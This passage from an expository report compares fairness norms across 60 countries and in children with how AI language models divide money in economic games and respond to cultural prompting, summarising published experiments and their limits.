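Only egalitarians equalize when one worker did better, so they make up 20% of the town. Only libertarians leave a lottery winner with everything, so they make up 25%. Meritocrats equalize after a lottery but not when one worker did better, so the 55 people who equalized in the luck version should include both egalitarians and meritocrats. Subtracting the 20% who are egalitarians leaves 35% who are meritocrats.

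These shares add up to 80%. The other 20% moved some of a lottery winner's money but not half of it, which fits none of the three views. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues describe libertarians more broadly, as people who accept inequality caused by luck. Taken literally, that description would include this 20% and raise the libertarian share from 25% to 45%. Published shares are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

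The estimates are also less precise than a sample of 65,000 suggests. A country with 1,000 respondents has only about 333 in each version, and the meritocratic share is the difference between two percentages, each with its own sampling error. If the town's 35% came from groups of that size, it could easily be off by 7 points in either direction.

### Why matters more than how much it costs

Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports that spectators worldwide left an average Gini of 0.366 when a lottery decided who got the money and 0.678 when the more productive worker had earned it. Adding a cost to redistribution raised the lottery figure only to 0.417. The 2020 draft reported a smaller effect for performance, 0.26, and the same effect for cost, 0.05. In both sets of results, the source of the inequality had at least five times as large an effect as the cost of redistribution.

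Economists might have expected cost to matter more, because they have long treated lost output as the main argument against redistribution. The model in the 2020 slides of Almås and colleagues shows what the small effect implies. A spectator gives the loser an amount *y* that makes this as large as possible:

−β(*y* − *m*)² − (*cy*)²

Here *m* is the amount the spectator thinks fair, *c* is the number of dollars lost for each dollar delivered, and β is the weight on fairness compared with waste. When redistribution is free, *c* is 0 and the best choice is *m*. In the cost version, *c* is 1 and the best choice is *m* × β ÷ (β + 1). A spectator who cares equally about fairness and waste (β = 1) would give the loser half of the fair amount, while one with a β of 9 would give 90% of the fair amount. Since the cost changed the average so little, most people seem to have a β closer to 9 than to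 1.

This is true of the general public in most of the countries, but in about a third of them people accepted clearly more inequality when redistribution was costly. Preuss and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University and found that the same 50% loss raised the Gini they accepted by 0.21, compared with 0.01 in an earlier sample of the American public. The students responded more strongly to cost than people in any of the 60 countries.

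The world averages also limit how common two of the views can be. Every spectator who leaves a lottery winner with everything contributes a Gini of 1, so an average of 0.366 means that at most about 37% of spectators did so. By the same reasoning, at most about 32% equalized in the merit version. On the stricter definitions, then, neither libertarians nor egalitarians can be a majority of the world's people. The averages limit the share of meritocrats much less, since it could be anything up to 63%.

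### The argument over luck

Countries differed most in how they treated the lottery winner. The table ranks nine of the 60 countries, using the charts in the 2020 draft. A rank of 1 means the least inequality or, in the last column, the smallest increase in inequality when performance replaced luck.

| Country | Inequality after a lottery | Inequality after a performance contest | Increase due to performance |
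|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 59 | 60 | 15 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Ranks can exaggerate small gaps, especially near the middle, but some of these contrasts are large. Americans and Chinese ranked next to each other in how much inequality they accepted when the better worker had earned the $6. When a lottery had decided who got the money, Americans ranked in the middle of all countries and Chinese at one end. Canadians removed almost as much of the inequality due to luck as Norwegians did, but left far more of the inequality due to performance.

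The source of the inequality made little difference to spectators in India and Bangladesh, apparently for different reasons. Many Indian spectators let the winner keep the money even when a lottery had decided who got it, so rewarding performance instead could add little to their number. Spectators in Bangladesh equalized more than those in any other country, even when one worker had done better.

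In China and India, a majority opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published paper. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that the libertarian view was most common in those two countries, though a separate survey of China, also covered by Science Norway, classed only about 20% of people as libertarians. The 2022 review by Almås and colleagues reports that meritocrats were scarce in China, India and many other low- and middle-income countries. Across all 60 countries, the meritocratic share rose with national income per person (correlation 0.62).

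Tungodden, one of the four researchers, told Science Norway that meritocracy is a Western idea and not a global one. This is reasonable as a description of averages, but a model that sorted countries into "Western" and "other" would get several of them wrong. Egypt and Jordan were among the five countries that left the least inequality after a lottery, while Germany and Spain were in the lower half of the table. The correlation with income also does not show the direction of cause. Rich countries may teach people that performance should decide pay, or people who believe this may build institutions that make a country rich.

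Norway and the United States are the best-documented pair, because Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) had already compared them in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, using about 1,000 spectators in each country. Averaged over all three versions, Americans left a Gini of 0.43 and Norwegians one of 0.24. Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians. The gap in inequality came from the rest, who leaned libertarian in the United States and egalitarian in Norway. About 87% of the spectators in the two countries fitted one of these three views.

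The views fit some groups much less well. Among the Cornell MBA students, 44% fitted none of them, compared with about 19% in four samples of the American public. Many of these students rewarded performance but also let a lottery winner keep part of the advantage. After a lottery, the students left a Gini of 0.43, compared with an average of 0.29 for the public. That gap is about two thirds as large as the gap between the United States and Norway, so findings about what Americans think is fair depend a good deal on which Americans are sampled.

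Demographic categories make much less difference. In the 2020 draft, sex, education and living in a city each shifted the average Gini by less than 0.02. However, these effects are averages over all three versions and can hide differences in people's reasons. The 2022 review reports, for example, that richer people within a country are more meritocratic. Someone who accepts less inequality from luck and more from performance may leave the same inequality overall as someone who treats the two alike.

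### How far to trust a single choice

The experiment relies on a lottery meaning the same thing everywhere, which Tungodden himself doubts. He told Science Norway that in some cultures people believe nothing happens by luck and every event has a meaning. A spectator who believes fate or God picked the winner is not approving of luck when she leaves the $6 with the winner. If she thinks fate rewards the deserving, she may even be a kind of meritocrat. Almås and colleagues plan to study whether religion explains some of the differences between countries.

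Small changes to the list of options can also have a large effect on what spectators choose. In *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game*, Telle and Tjøtta added a separate option labelled as no redistribution, without changing the divisions that spectators could choose. The share of spectators who left the earnings alone rose from 12.3% to 38.0%. If luck had caused the inequality, the rules above would have classified three times as many spectators as libertarians, even though nobody's principles had changed.

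This is a serious problem for estimating what percentage of a country is libertarian. It matters less for comparing countries, because people in all 60 chose from similar lists of options, with leaving things alone listed first. But it would affect those comparisons too if the order or wording of the options swayed some populations more than others.

Some evidence suggests that the choices reflect more than the options spectators were given. In the 2020 draft, spectators who left less inequality were also more likely to say that their government should reduce the gap between rich and poor. People in more unequal countries, and in more unequal regions within countries, accepted more inequality in the experiment. People worldwide tended to think that luck does more than merit to make some richer than others, but these beliefs were unrelated to their choices as spectators. So the task seems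 to capture a part of people's politics that questions about the causes of wealth don't.

Disagreement about luck will also cause the most trouble for anyone who wants AI advice to rest on shared norms, since a model can't recommend both splitting a lottery prize equally and letting the winner keep it.

### Where the differences begin

Adults have had decades to absorb local ideas about who deserves what, so studies of children can show which parts of fairness appear nearly everywhere and which ones a society adds.

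In simple sharing games, almost all 3- and 4-year-olds choose selfishly, while most 7- and 8-year-olds prefer to remove an unfair inequality, according to research summarized by Almås and colleagues (2022). In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake and colleagues (2015) distinguish *disadvantageous inequity aversion*, refusing to get less than a peer, from *advantageous inequity aversion*, refusing to get more. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, in which case neither child got any.

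By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting divisions that left them with less than another child. Children in only three of the societies (Canada, the United States and Uganda) also rejected divisions that left them with more, and they started doing so at a later age. This difference makes sense if the first kind of refusal is partly about status or envy, since a child gives up little to stop a rival from getting ahead. Giving up a large pile of sweets because someone else has a small one is a more demanding kind of fairness, which apparently not every society teaches its children.

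Ideas about merit also vary. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015) let children in three societies divide rewards they had earned together. German children shared almost exactly in proportion to each child's contribution. Children of the Samburu, a herding people in Kenya among whom elders have great authority, took no account of contributions. Children of the ǂAkhoe Haiǁom, a people in Namibia who live partly by hunting and gathering, divided more equally than the other two groups and gave merit only a small role. The children were players rather than spectators, because they were dividing their own rewards, and three societies are too few to show why the groups differed. Still, the results suggest that children learn to divide rewards by contribution.

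Even in Norway, the meritocratic view takes time to develop. In an experiment with students aged 10 to 18, which the 2022 review also covers, most fifth-graders were egalitarians, but from seventh grade onward most students were meritocrats. Maturation, schooling and local culture could each explain the change, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

A randomized trial in the United States gives better evidence that experience affects children's ideas of fairness. Researchers assigned 3- and 4-year-olds to a full-time preschool, to a programme that taught their parents to teach them at home, or to a control group that received neither. More than two years after the programme ended, the preschool group was more egalitarian than the control group. Early schooling can therefore lead to somewhat different ideas of fairness even among children in the same town.

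House and colleagues (2020) directly studied how children in eight societies respond to norms. Adults' willingness to share followed what others in their society judged to be right. The researchers also presented children with a new norm about sharing, and children's responsiveness to it increased with age in much the same way in all eight societies. Differences in sharing between the societies emerged at about the same age, in middle childhood. These findings fit the idea that children everywhere develop a similar readiness to follow norms, and then follow the norms around them.

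Some of those norms come from adults' decisions about children. Four researchers, two of them from the 60-country team, asked more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway whether to redistribute a reward that only one of two children had received for the same task. Urban (2025) reports in *Fair or Unfair?* that Norwegians were far more inclined to equalize. When the reward had been assigned by luck, Norwegian adults accepted almost no inequality between children, Tungodden told Science Norway. Chinese adults accepted nearly as much inequality between five-year-olds as between adult workers.

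## How do AI models divide and judge without a cultural cue?

Fairness norms differ across countries, so a chatbot's default responses will match some people's views better than others'. Researchers have mostly studied these defaults by making the model a party to the division, and less often by asking it to judge a division between other people.

### Offers from 7% to 68%

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave six models released between 2023 and 2025 the ultimatum game, with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either divided the money on its own behalf or advised a human proposer, and the responder was either a person or another AI. No prompt named a country or gave the model a character to play. Araujo and Uhlig asked each question at least 50 times and also asked for the smallest share the model would accept as a responder.

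| Model | Average offer | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version (DeepSeek) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes. In the selfish mode, which they name after Spock from *Star Trek*, the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts any offer. In the human mode, the proposer offers close to half and the responder refuses low offers. In the altruistic mode, the proposer offers well over half. The modes describe answers rather than models, because a model could switch between them when the prompt changed.

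Llama 3.3's average offer of 44% is what a student might make, but it combines two patterns that students don't show. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the model offered about 92% of $10 when it played another AI on its own behalf, and only about 20% when it advised a human facing an AI.

The 92% may be less strange than it looks, because an AI has no use for $10. Experimenters pay human players so that their choices cost them real money, but a model has no money to lose. Answers given as advice are probably the better guide to what users will get, and four of the six models offered less when advising a person.

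The size of the stake also affected what share some models offered. Students offer much the same percentage of a large sum as of a small one, but Llama 3.2's offers fell by 13 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the stake, from about 83% of $10 to roughly 44% of $10,000. Gemma offered a larger percentage as the stake grew, and GPT-5 mini's percentage hardly changed.

The models also had to explain their offers, and in many explanations of generous offers they described rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for instance, advised a human to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, to be sure of getting something. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers reflect fear of rejection. If so, the offers show poor calibration more than generosity, because most people would accept half. But Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons may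 not be what produced its answer. Some of the explanations also got the game theory wrong.

GPT-5 mini instead recommended offering 1%, giving the textbook argument that a rational responder accepts any positive amount. This is poor advice even for someone who cares only about money, because more than half of all responders in the second round of field experiments would have rejected an offer of 10%.

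Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models with villagers in Northeast India who had played the ultimatum game in an earlier experiment for up to 20,000 rupees, or about 1,600 hours of local wages. The villagers offered only 19% on average, but their instructions had pointed out that the smallest offer would earn them the most if the responder only wanted money. The models received almost the same text, plus a request to answer as if they were human. That request and the mention of rupees are cues of a sort, so the models' answers are not quite default responses.

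Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20%, almost exactly the villagers' average. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%, even though the instructions gave reasons to make a low offer. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4%. Opus matched the villagers only on average, since they offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, while its share went up and down. Half of the models, including Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, whereas people give more in the ultimatum game.

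*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest survey of recent models, testing 25 of them on 38 games. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the stake, in line with people, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The models differed more in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who play once cooperate about 37% of the time.

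Affonso also found large changes from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. The newest models in the study were from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generation. Because cooperation changed so much between generations, these figures may not hold for models released in autumn 2026.

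### Giving when nobody can refuse

The recipient in a dictator game can't reject the offer, so the game gives a cleaner measure than games where fear of rejection can affect how much a model gives. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran it on eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini. They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each version ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit or the system prompt (the instructions a company places before the user's message), one at a time.

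Most of the models chose an equal split, whereas people give about 28% on average. When a model did not split the money equally, it usually gave more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen 2.5, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tended to keep it.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but longer ones from real products sometimes had a large effect. The system prompts from DeepSeek's and Grok's chatbots made both Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini much more generous, though Claude's had little effect on any model. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was written as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half throughout.

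A result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash divides money in general. The measurement is also somewhat noisy. Einwiller and colleagues had each model convert its own written answers into numbers, and they left out refusals.

The risk of rejection may explain the models' large offers in the ultimatum game, but it cannot explain why they also gave away more than half when the recipient could not refuse.

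A newer test suggests that AI models still differ from people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that no model's giving in the dictator game matched the human benchmark. People usually contribute less as a public goods game is repeated, but contributions fell in only one of eleven models and rose in seven. The human decline isn't especially hard to produce, since a simple program that contributes when others do reproduced it.

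### Dividing things between other people

A model's judgments about other people's shares are better evidence of what it treats as fair. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest way to distribute objects that can't be divided. They compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same problems in a 2007 study.

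Here are the numbers from one of their examples, with invented names. Ruth and Mei have three things to share, and each object is worth a different amount to each of them:

| | Clock | Rug | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Mei | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If Ruth takes the lamp and Mei takes the clock, each has something worth 35 to her. That split is equal, but it wastes the rug, and Ruth would rather have Mei's clock. If Ruth takes the clock and Mei takes the rug, neither envies the other, though Ruth is slightly better off (45 against 40). Giving Ruth the lamp as well creates the most total value, 120, but leaves her with twice as much as Mei.

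People often chose equality even when it meant waste. In one problem with a single perfectly equal solution, 33% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In another problem, 55% of people used a small amount of available money to make everyone equally well off. GPT-4o did so 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never did. The models tended instead to avoid either envy or waste.

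GPT-4o and Claude favored equality more when they chose from a list, so the earlier result may not mean that they cared less about equality than people did. Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five possible allocations and asked for the fairest one. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

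For GPT-4o and Claude, then, much of the trouble was finding an equal solution rather than recognizing one as fair. Their explanations support this. The models often gave out the objects one at a time to whoever valued each most, which is easy but rarely produces equality, and they made mistakes comparing numbers. The menu also made it easier to agree with people, since most of its options were the five most popular human answers.

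This gap is a concern for anyone who tests models against field data, because a model that proposes an odd division may have an unusual idea of fairness or may have simply failed to work out the division it would have preferred. The models tested here date from 2024, and models that are better at arithmetic may show a smaller gap.

Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients in some problems. People's answers didn't change significantly when they had a stake in the outcome, but the models' answers did, sometimes in their own favour and sometimes against it. A model's choices when it has a stake therefore can't be used to measure what it judges fair when it has none.

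None of these problems involved luck or effort, so they can't show whether a model would let a lottery winner keep the $6, the question on which countries differed most in the 60-country experiment.

### Punishing a 16–14 split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 act as onlookers to a division of points, along with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults whose average age was about 24. Two workers had jointly earned 30 points, and one of them proposed a split that ranged from 15–15 to 20–10. The onlooker had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, between 0 and 9, to punish the proposer by wiping out the proposer's earnings.

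People punished more often as the split grew less equal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models came closer to following a rule of punishing every split except 15–15. Their rate of punishment jumped at 16–14 and then stayed roughly level. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. As with the $10, the models had no real money at stake.

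Two features of the design make it hard to treat these as default responses. Liu and colleagues gave each copy of a model the profile of one human participant, with age, sex and scores on five psychological scales. Copies without a profile resembled people less. The prompts also asked for a rating of feelings before each decision. The models punished less without that request, so part of the harshness came from the procedure.

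The language models applied the rule that any offer below half should be punished almost without exception. People in large communities also tended to punish such offers, but the smallest inequality in those field experiments was a 60–40 split, which is more unequal than 16–14. In some societies, most people would not pay to punish even someone who kept everything.

In human groups, the option to punish raises contributions to a common fund. But when AI models played one another in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, the option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible.

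### Which humans do the defaults resemble?

The claim that language models are closest to WEIRD populations comes largely from Atari and colleagues. In their survey data, GPT's answers were most like those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were least like those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Richer countries' answers were more like GPT's, with a correlation of 0.85 between national income and similarity.

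Atari and colleagues found the same lean in a test of thinking style, in which the task is to choose the two most closely related words from a set such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". WEIRD people are more likely to pair "hair" with "beard", because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair "hair" with "shampoo", because one is used on the other. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

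But they did not test GPT on economic games. They also found that GPT was an outlier from every nation in the survey on some dimensions, which summaries tend to omit. GPT was most similar to WEIRD populations, but the correlation with cultural distance doesn't show that it closely resembled any population.

Later work on moral questions, such as the multilingual study by Vicario and colleagues, has mostly confirmed the lean. Results from the games are less consistent. Average ultimatum offers in the first 15 small-scale societies ran from 25% to 57%, a range of 32 points, while offers from Araujo and Uhlig's six models covered 60 points. GPT-5 mini offered less than any of those societies, and Mistral and Llama 3.2 offered more than all of them, so any claim about which humans AI resembles has to specify the model.

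In the dictator game, AI models' most common default in 2025 was an equal split. This is closer to how adults outside universities in industrialized countries behave than to how students do, so it may well be a WEIRD answer. But equal offers were also common in many small-scale societies, at least in the ultimatum game, so an equal split doesn't identify any one population.

An offer of 68% is harder to describe as WEIRD. If models simply exaggerated Western habits, their offers should cluster around half, because in the field data offers rise towards half as communities buy more of their food. Nothing suggests that more exposure to markets would push offers past half. Student samples are even further from 68%, since their average offers are below half.

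The nearest human parallels come from non-WEIRD societies. Proposers in Lamalera and among the Au and Gnau sometimes offered more than half, which fitted local customs of sharing whales or giving gifts. Nothing suggests that the models' offers reflected any such custom. Many of the models' explanations described a large offer as the safe choice, but among the Au and Gnau large offers were no safer than small ones.

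"WEIRD" may therefore be right about where a model's text came from and wrong about how the model divides money. GPT-5 mini is a good example. Its offers follow an argument from economics textbooks, which are about as WEIRD a source as one could find, but no WEIRD population that anyone has tested plays that way. The generous models look more like assistants that give way too easily. (Whether users want that from an AI that divides money for them is a separate question.)

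AI models' answers also vary much less than those of people within a single community. Araujo and Uhlig cut their repetitions of each question from 100 to 50 because the answers varied so little. A model could match a society's average exactly without reproducing the range of answers its members give, since it behaves like one person answering again and again.

Models can also differ from people in when they cooperate. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when defectors no longer risk retaliation, 10% to 20% of people typically still cooperate. In Affonso's ten-round tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth.

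### Where the defaults come from

Training text is the most obvious explanation for why a model's survey answers would resemble those of rich, connected countries, which produce most of the text. It may also supply the answers to the games directly. One of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces that Polachek and colleagues reproduce includes the claim that proposers in many experiments offer around 30% to 40%, which the model used to choose its own offer. When this happens, a model's offer partly reflects what students did in laboratory experiments. Araujo and Uhlig saw little use of past results in their models' explanations.

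Training text alone can't easily explain why models differ so much, since developers all draw heavily on the public web. In Affonso's data, the company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Anthropic's four most capable models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. This suggests that something companies do differently affects cooperation, but they differ both in how they filter text and in what they do afterwards. The company also doesn't explain all the variation, because Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time.

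The usual explanation for AI models' excessive generosity is that they are trained on human ratings. Raters tend to reward politeness and helpfulness, and a model might carry this over into giving money away. Araujo and Uhlig think this is likely but didn't test it. Affonso cites experiments on moral decisions in which training on human ratings strengthened biases already present in the original model. The direct test for dividing money would be to give a model the same games before and after this training.

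Written principles are a third possibility. Some developers, including Anthropic, train their models to follow a document that describes how the models should behave. The closest evidence comes from system prompts, which are written instructions given to a model when it is used, not during training. Einwiller and colleagues showed that one company's general-purpose system prompt can make another company's model more generous. This makes it plausible that principles used in training have a similar effect, but the study didn't test them.

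Training models to reason step by step might explain the selfish defaults, which nothing discussed so far does. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models became more consistent when they reasoned before answering, and that they tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff even when nobody had told them to. This fits DeepSeek-R1's offers of 4%, but it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, since that is also a reasoning model and offered 38%. The paper's main tests used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the payoff finding comes mostly from gambles, in which there is no other person to be fair to.

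Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in the dictator game. With no character to play, the model gave away 46.4% on average, close to the 49.1% it gave when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker. When the prompt called it "selfish", it gave 22.1%.

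Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. Some of these features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", while others promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal".

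To check that the features affected the choice, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set some features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing about 330 features that are usually active in multi-step reasoning cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the same number of features, picked at random from the less relevant ones, cut it by only 0.6 points.

They also pushed the model's activity in the generous or selfish direction with no character in the prompt. Gifts moved towards half with the generous push and towards nothing with the selfish one, and the same pushes worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor decides how much to send to a partner who may send some back, Llama normally sent 16.4% of its money. The generous push raised this to 43.2%, and the selfish push lowered it to 2.8%. Answers to number puzzles unrelated to sharing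 barely changed.

This is good evidence that the model's giving depends on fairly general features and isn't just a stock answer to a famous game. It doesn't show where those features came from. Pretraining could have created them, with training on human ratings only strengthening the generous ones, or they could come largely from the ratings. Looking for the same features in the version of Llama that Meta released without training on human ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

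## Can AI models predict the fairness norms of a named society?

A model that splits equally by default might still be able to predict that a Machiguenga villager would probably offer about a quarter. To test this, researchers have to tell the model which society's answer to predict.

### Four kinds of cue

Prompting a model to answer as people in a particular society would is usually called cultural prompting. Suppose researchers want to know what a woman in Dhaka would do as a spectator when a lottery has given one worker $6 and the other nothing. The simplest cue is a country label, such as "answer as a person from Bangladesh". A demographic persona adds personal details, as in "You are a 34-year-old woman living in Dhaka." Another approach is to ask the question in Bengali without naming a country, in the hope that the model will draw on what Bengali speakers have written. In the most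 elaborate approach, software collects web pages or ethnographies about the society and gives the model a profile to read before it answers.

Each cue can fail in a different way. A label helps only if the model already knows something true about the country, and it may bring up a stereotype instead. Language is an imprecise cue, since Spanish is spoken in Spain and most of Latin America, and hardly any text exists in the Hadza language. A profile can supply facts the model lacks, but it also reflects the mistakes and interests of the people who wrote its sources.

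### Six synthetic societies

In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino and colleagues used profiles of the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché, Orma and Yanomami to build "synthetic cultural agents". For each society, software searched Google for what characterizes the tribe, split the resulting pages into pieces and selected the ten most relevant. A language model condensed these into a profile covering way of life, kinship, economy, politics and values. GPT-3.5 then received the profile and an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper.

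The stake was $10, which the prompt described as a day's worth of work. The researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each split from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, rather than asking for an offer. They repeated each question 100 times, so each agent gave 1,100 answers in each role (dictator, ultimatum proposer and responder).

They concluded that the agents "qualitatively resemble" real people. Their appendix gives the full counts, so readers can check this against the first round of field experiments. The table covers the five societies with human data. The agent's average offer weights each offer by how often the agent agreed to make it. A "low" offer is 10% to 30%.

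| Society | People: average offer | Agent: average offer | People: all offers rejected | Agent: low offers rejected | Agent: equal splits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 5% | 54% | 43% |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 24% | 77% | 17% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0% | 68% | 41% |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | 4% | 72% | 46% |
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0% | 73% | 39% |

The human averages span 22 points, while the agents' averages span about four and are also in the wrong order. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers of the five societies, but their agent made the second highest, and the Aché fell from first among the humans to fourth among the agents. The rank correlation between the human and agent averages is zero. With five societies and such small gaps between agents, the correlation could easily have been somewhat higher or lower, but there is no sign here that the profiles helped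 GPT-3.5 predict which societies offer more.

The responders did a little better. The Hadza agent rejected low offers more often than the other four agents, and real Hadza also rejected the most. González Bonorino and colleagues write that the Hadza agent rejected significantly more than both the Machiguenga and the Tsimane agents, but their pairwise tests support this only for the Machiguenga (for the Tsimane, p = 0.2).

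The agents' rejection rates are far too high. Real Tsimane and Aché responders never turned down an offer, yet the agents modeled on them refused around 70% of low offers and 40% of equal splits. The researchers accept that the agents rejected too much, and suggest that the profiles may have captured how much more these societies now buy and sell than they did in the 1990s. That could explain some extra rejections of low offers, since American students reject plenty of those, but not the rejections of equal splits, which students accept.

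The dictator game results are even stranger, because the agents mostly declined to divide the money at all. Someone with a single gift in mind would accept one of the eleven splits in each of the 100 rounds, for a total of 100 acceptances. Out of 1,100 answers each, the Tsimane agent accepted 46 times, the Aché agent 13 times and the Yanomami agent four times. The prompt's wording may explain this. It said that an experimenter "proposes" a gift of at most some amount and asked whether the agent accepted, which isn't how a dictator game normally works.

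When the Tsimane agent did say yes, it most often gave nothing (21 of 46 times). The researchers count this as a success because Tsimane families are economically independent and the agent looked more self-interested than the Aché one. The agent's gifts fit that description of Tsimane society, but they didn't match what real Tsimane dictators gave. According to the researchers' own summary of the human data, those dictators most often gave half, and 41% on average. The average in the first round of field experiments was lower, at 32%, but hardly anyone gave nothing.

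The same thing seems to have happened with the Hadza. In one answer the researchers reproduce, the Hadza agent turns down $6 out of $10 because getting more than the proposer would go against Hadza egalitarianism. That inference is reasonable given a profile that stresses communal sharing, but real Hadza share meat partly because others pester them to, and their most common offer was 20%.

The sources make this kind of error likely. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the sources, which commonly included Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, were written mostly by WEIRD people. The search results for the Hadza also included a radio story about their gut bacteria and a blog post calling their lifestyle "depression-proof". Pages like these describe a people's ideals and diet, but rarely how someone treats an anonymous partner who might reject a small offer of money. The researchers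 suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected from the people themselves.

The WEIRD benchmark, ChatGPT without a profile, didn't behave like students either. It was more generous than WEIRD people as a dictator, never agreeing to give nothing, and much harsher as a responder, rejecting almost every offer up to and including half. An agent that differs from this benchmark therefore isn't necessarily less WEIRD.

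Nobody can check the Yanomami agent against real behavior, because no one had run these games with the Yanomami. The researchers say its offers came closest to those of a purely selfish player. Such a player would keep everything as dictator and accept any amount as responder, but the agent agreed to keep everything only once in 100 attempts and refused 91% of low offers. The researchers speculate that the agent avoided exchange because it creates lasting obligations among the Yanomami. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 simply tended to say no after reading that particular profile.

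These results can be called a resemblance because González Bonorino and colleagues looked for three broad findings from fieldwork: people aren't purely selfish, societies differ, and a society's economy and customs shape how its members play. The agents show the first two, and the differences between agents are too large to be chance. But they would have passed those two tests just as easily if someone had swapped the labels on the six profiles, and a forecast has to be right for each society.

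The researchers propose using the agents to pilot experiments and generate hypotheses, not to replace fieldwork. They also say that a proper test would profile an unstudied society before running the games there, partly because GPT-3.5's training data may have included the published results. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the researchers also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for the decisions and saw no significant gain in reasoning or coherence.

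### Seventy thousand virtual respondents

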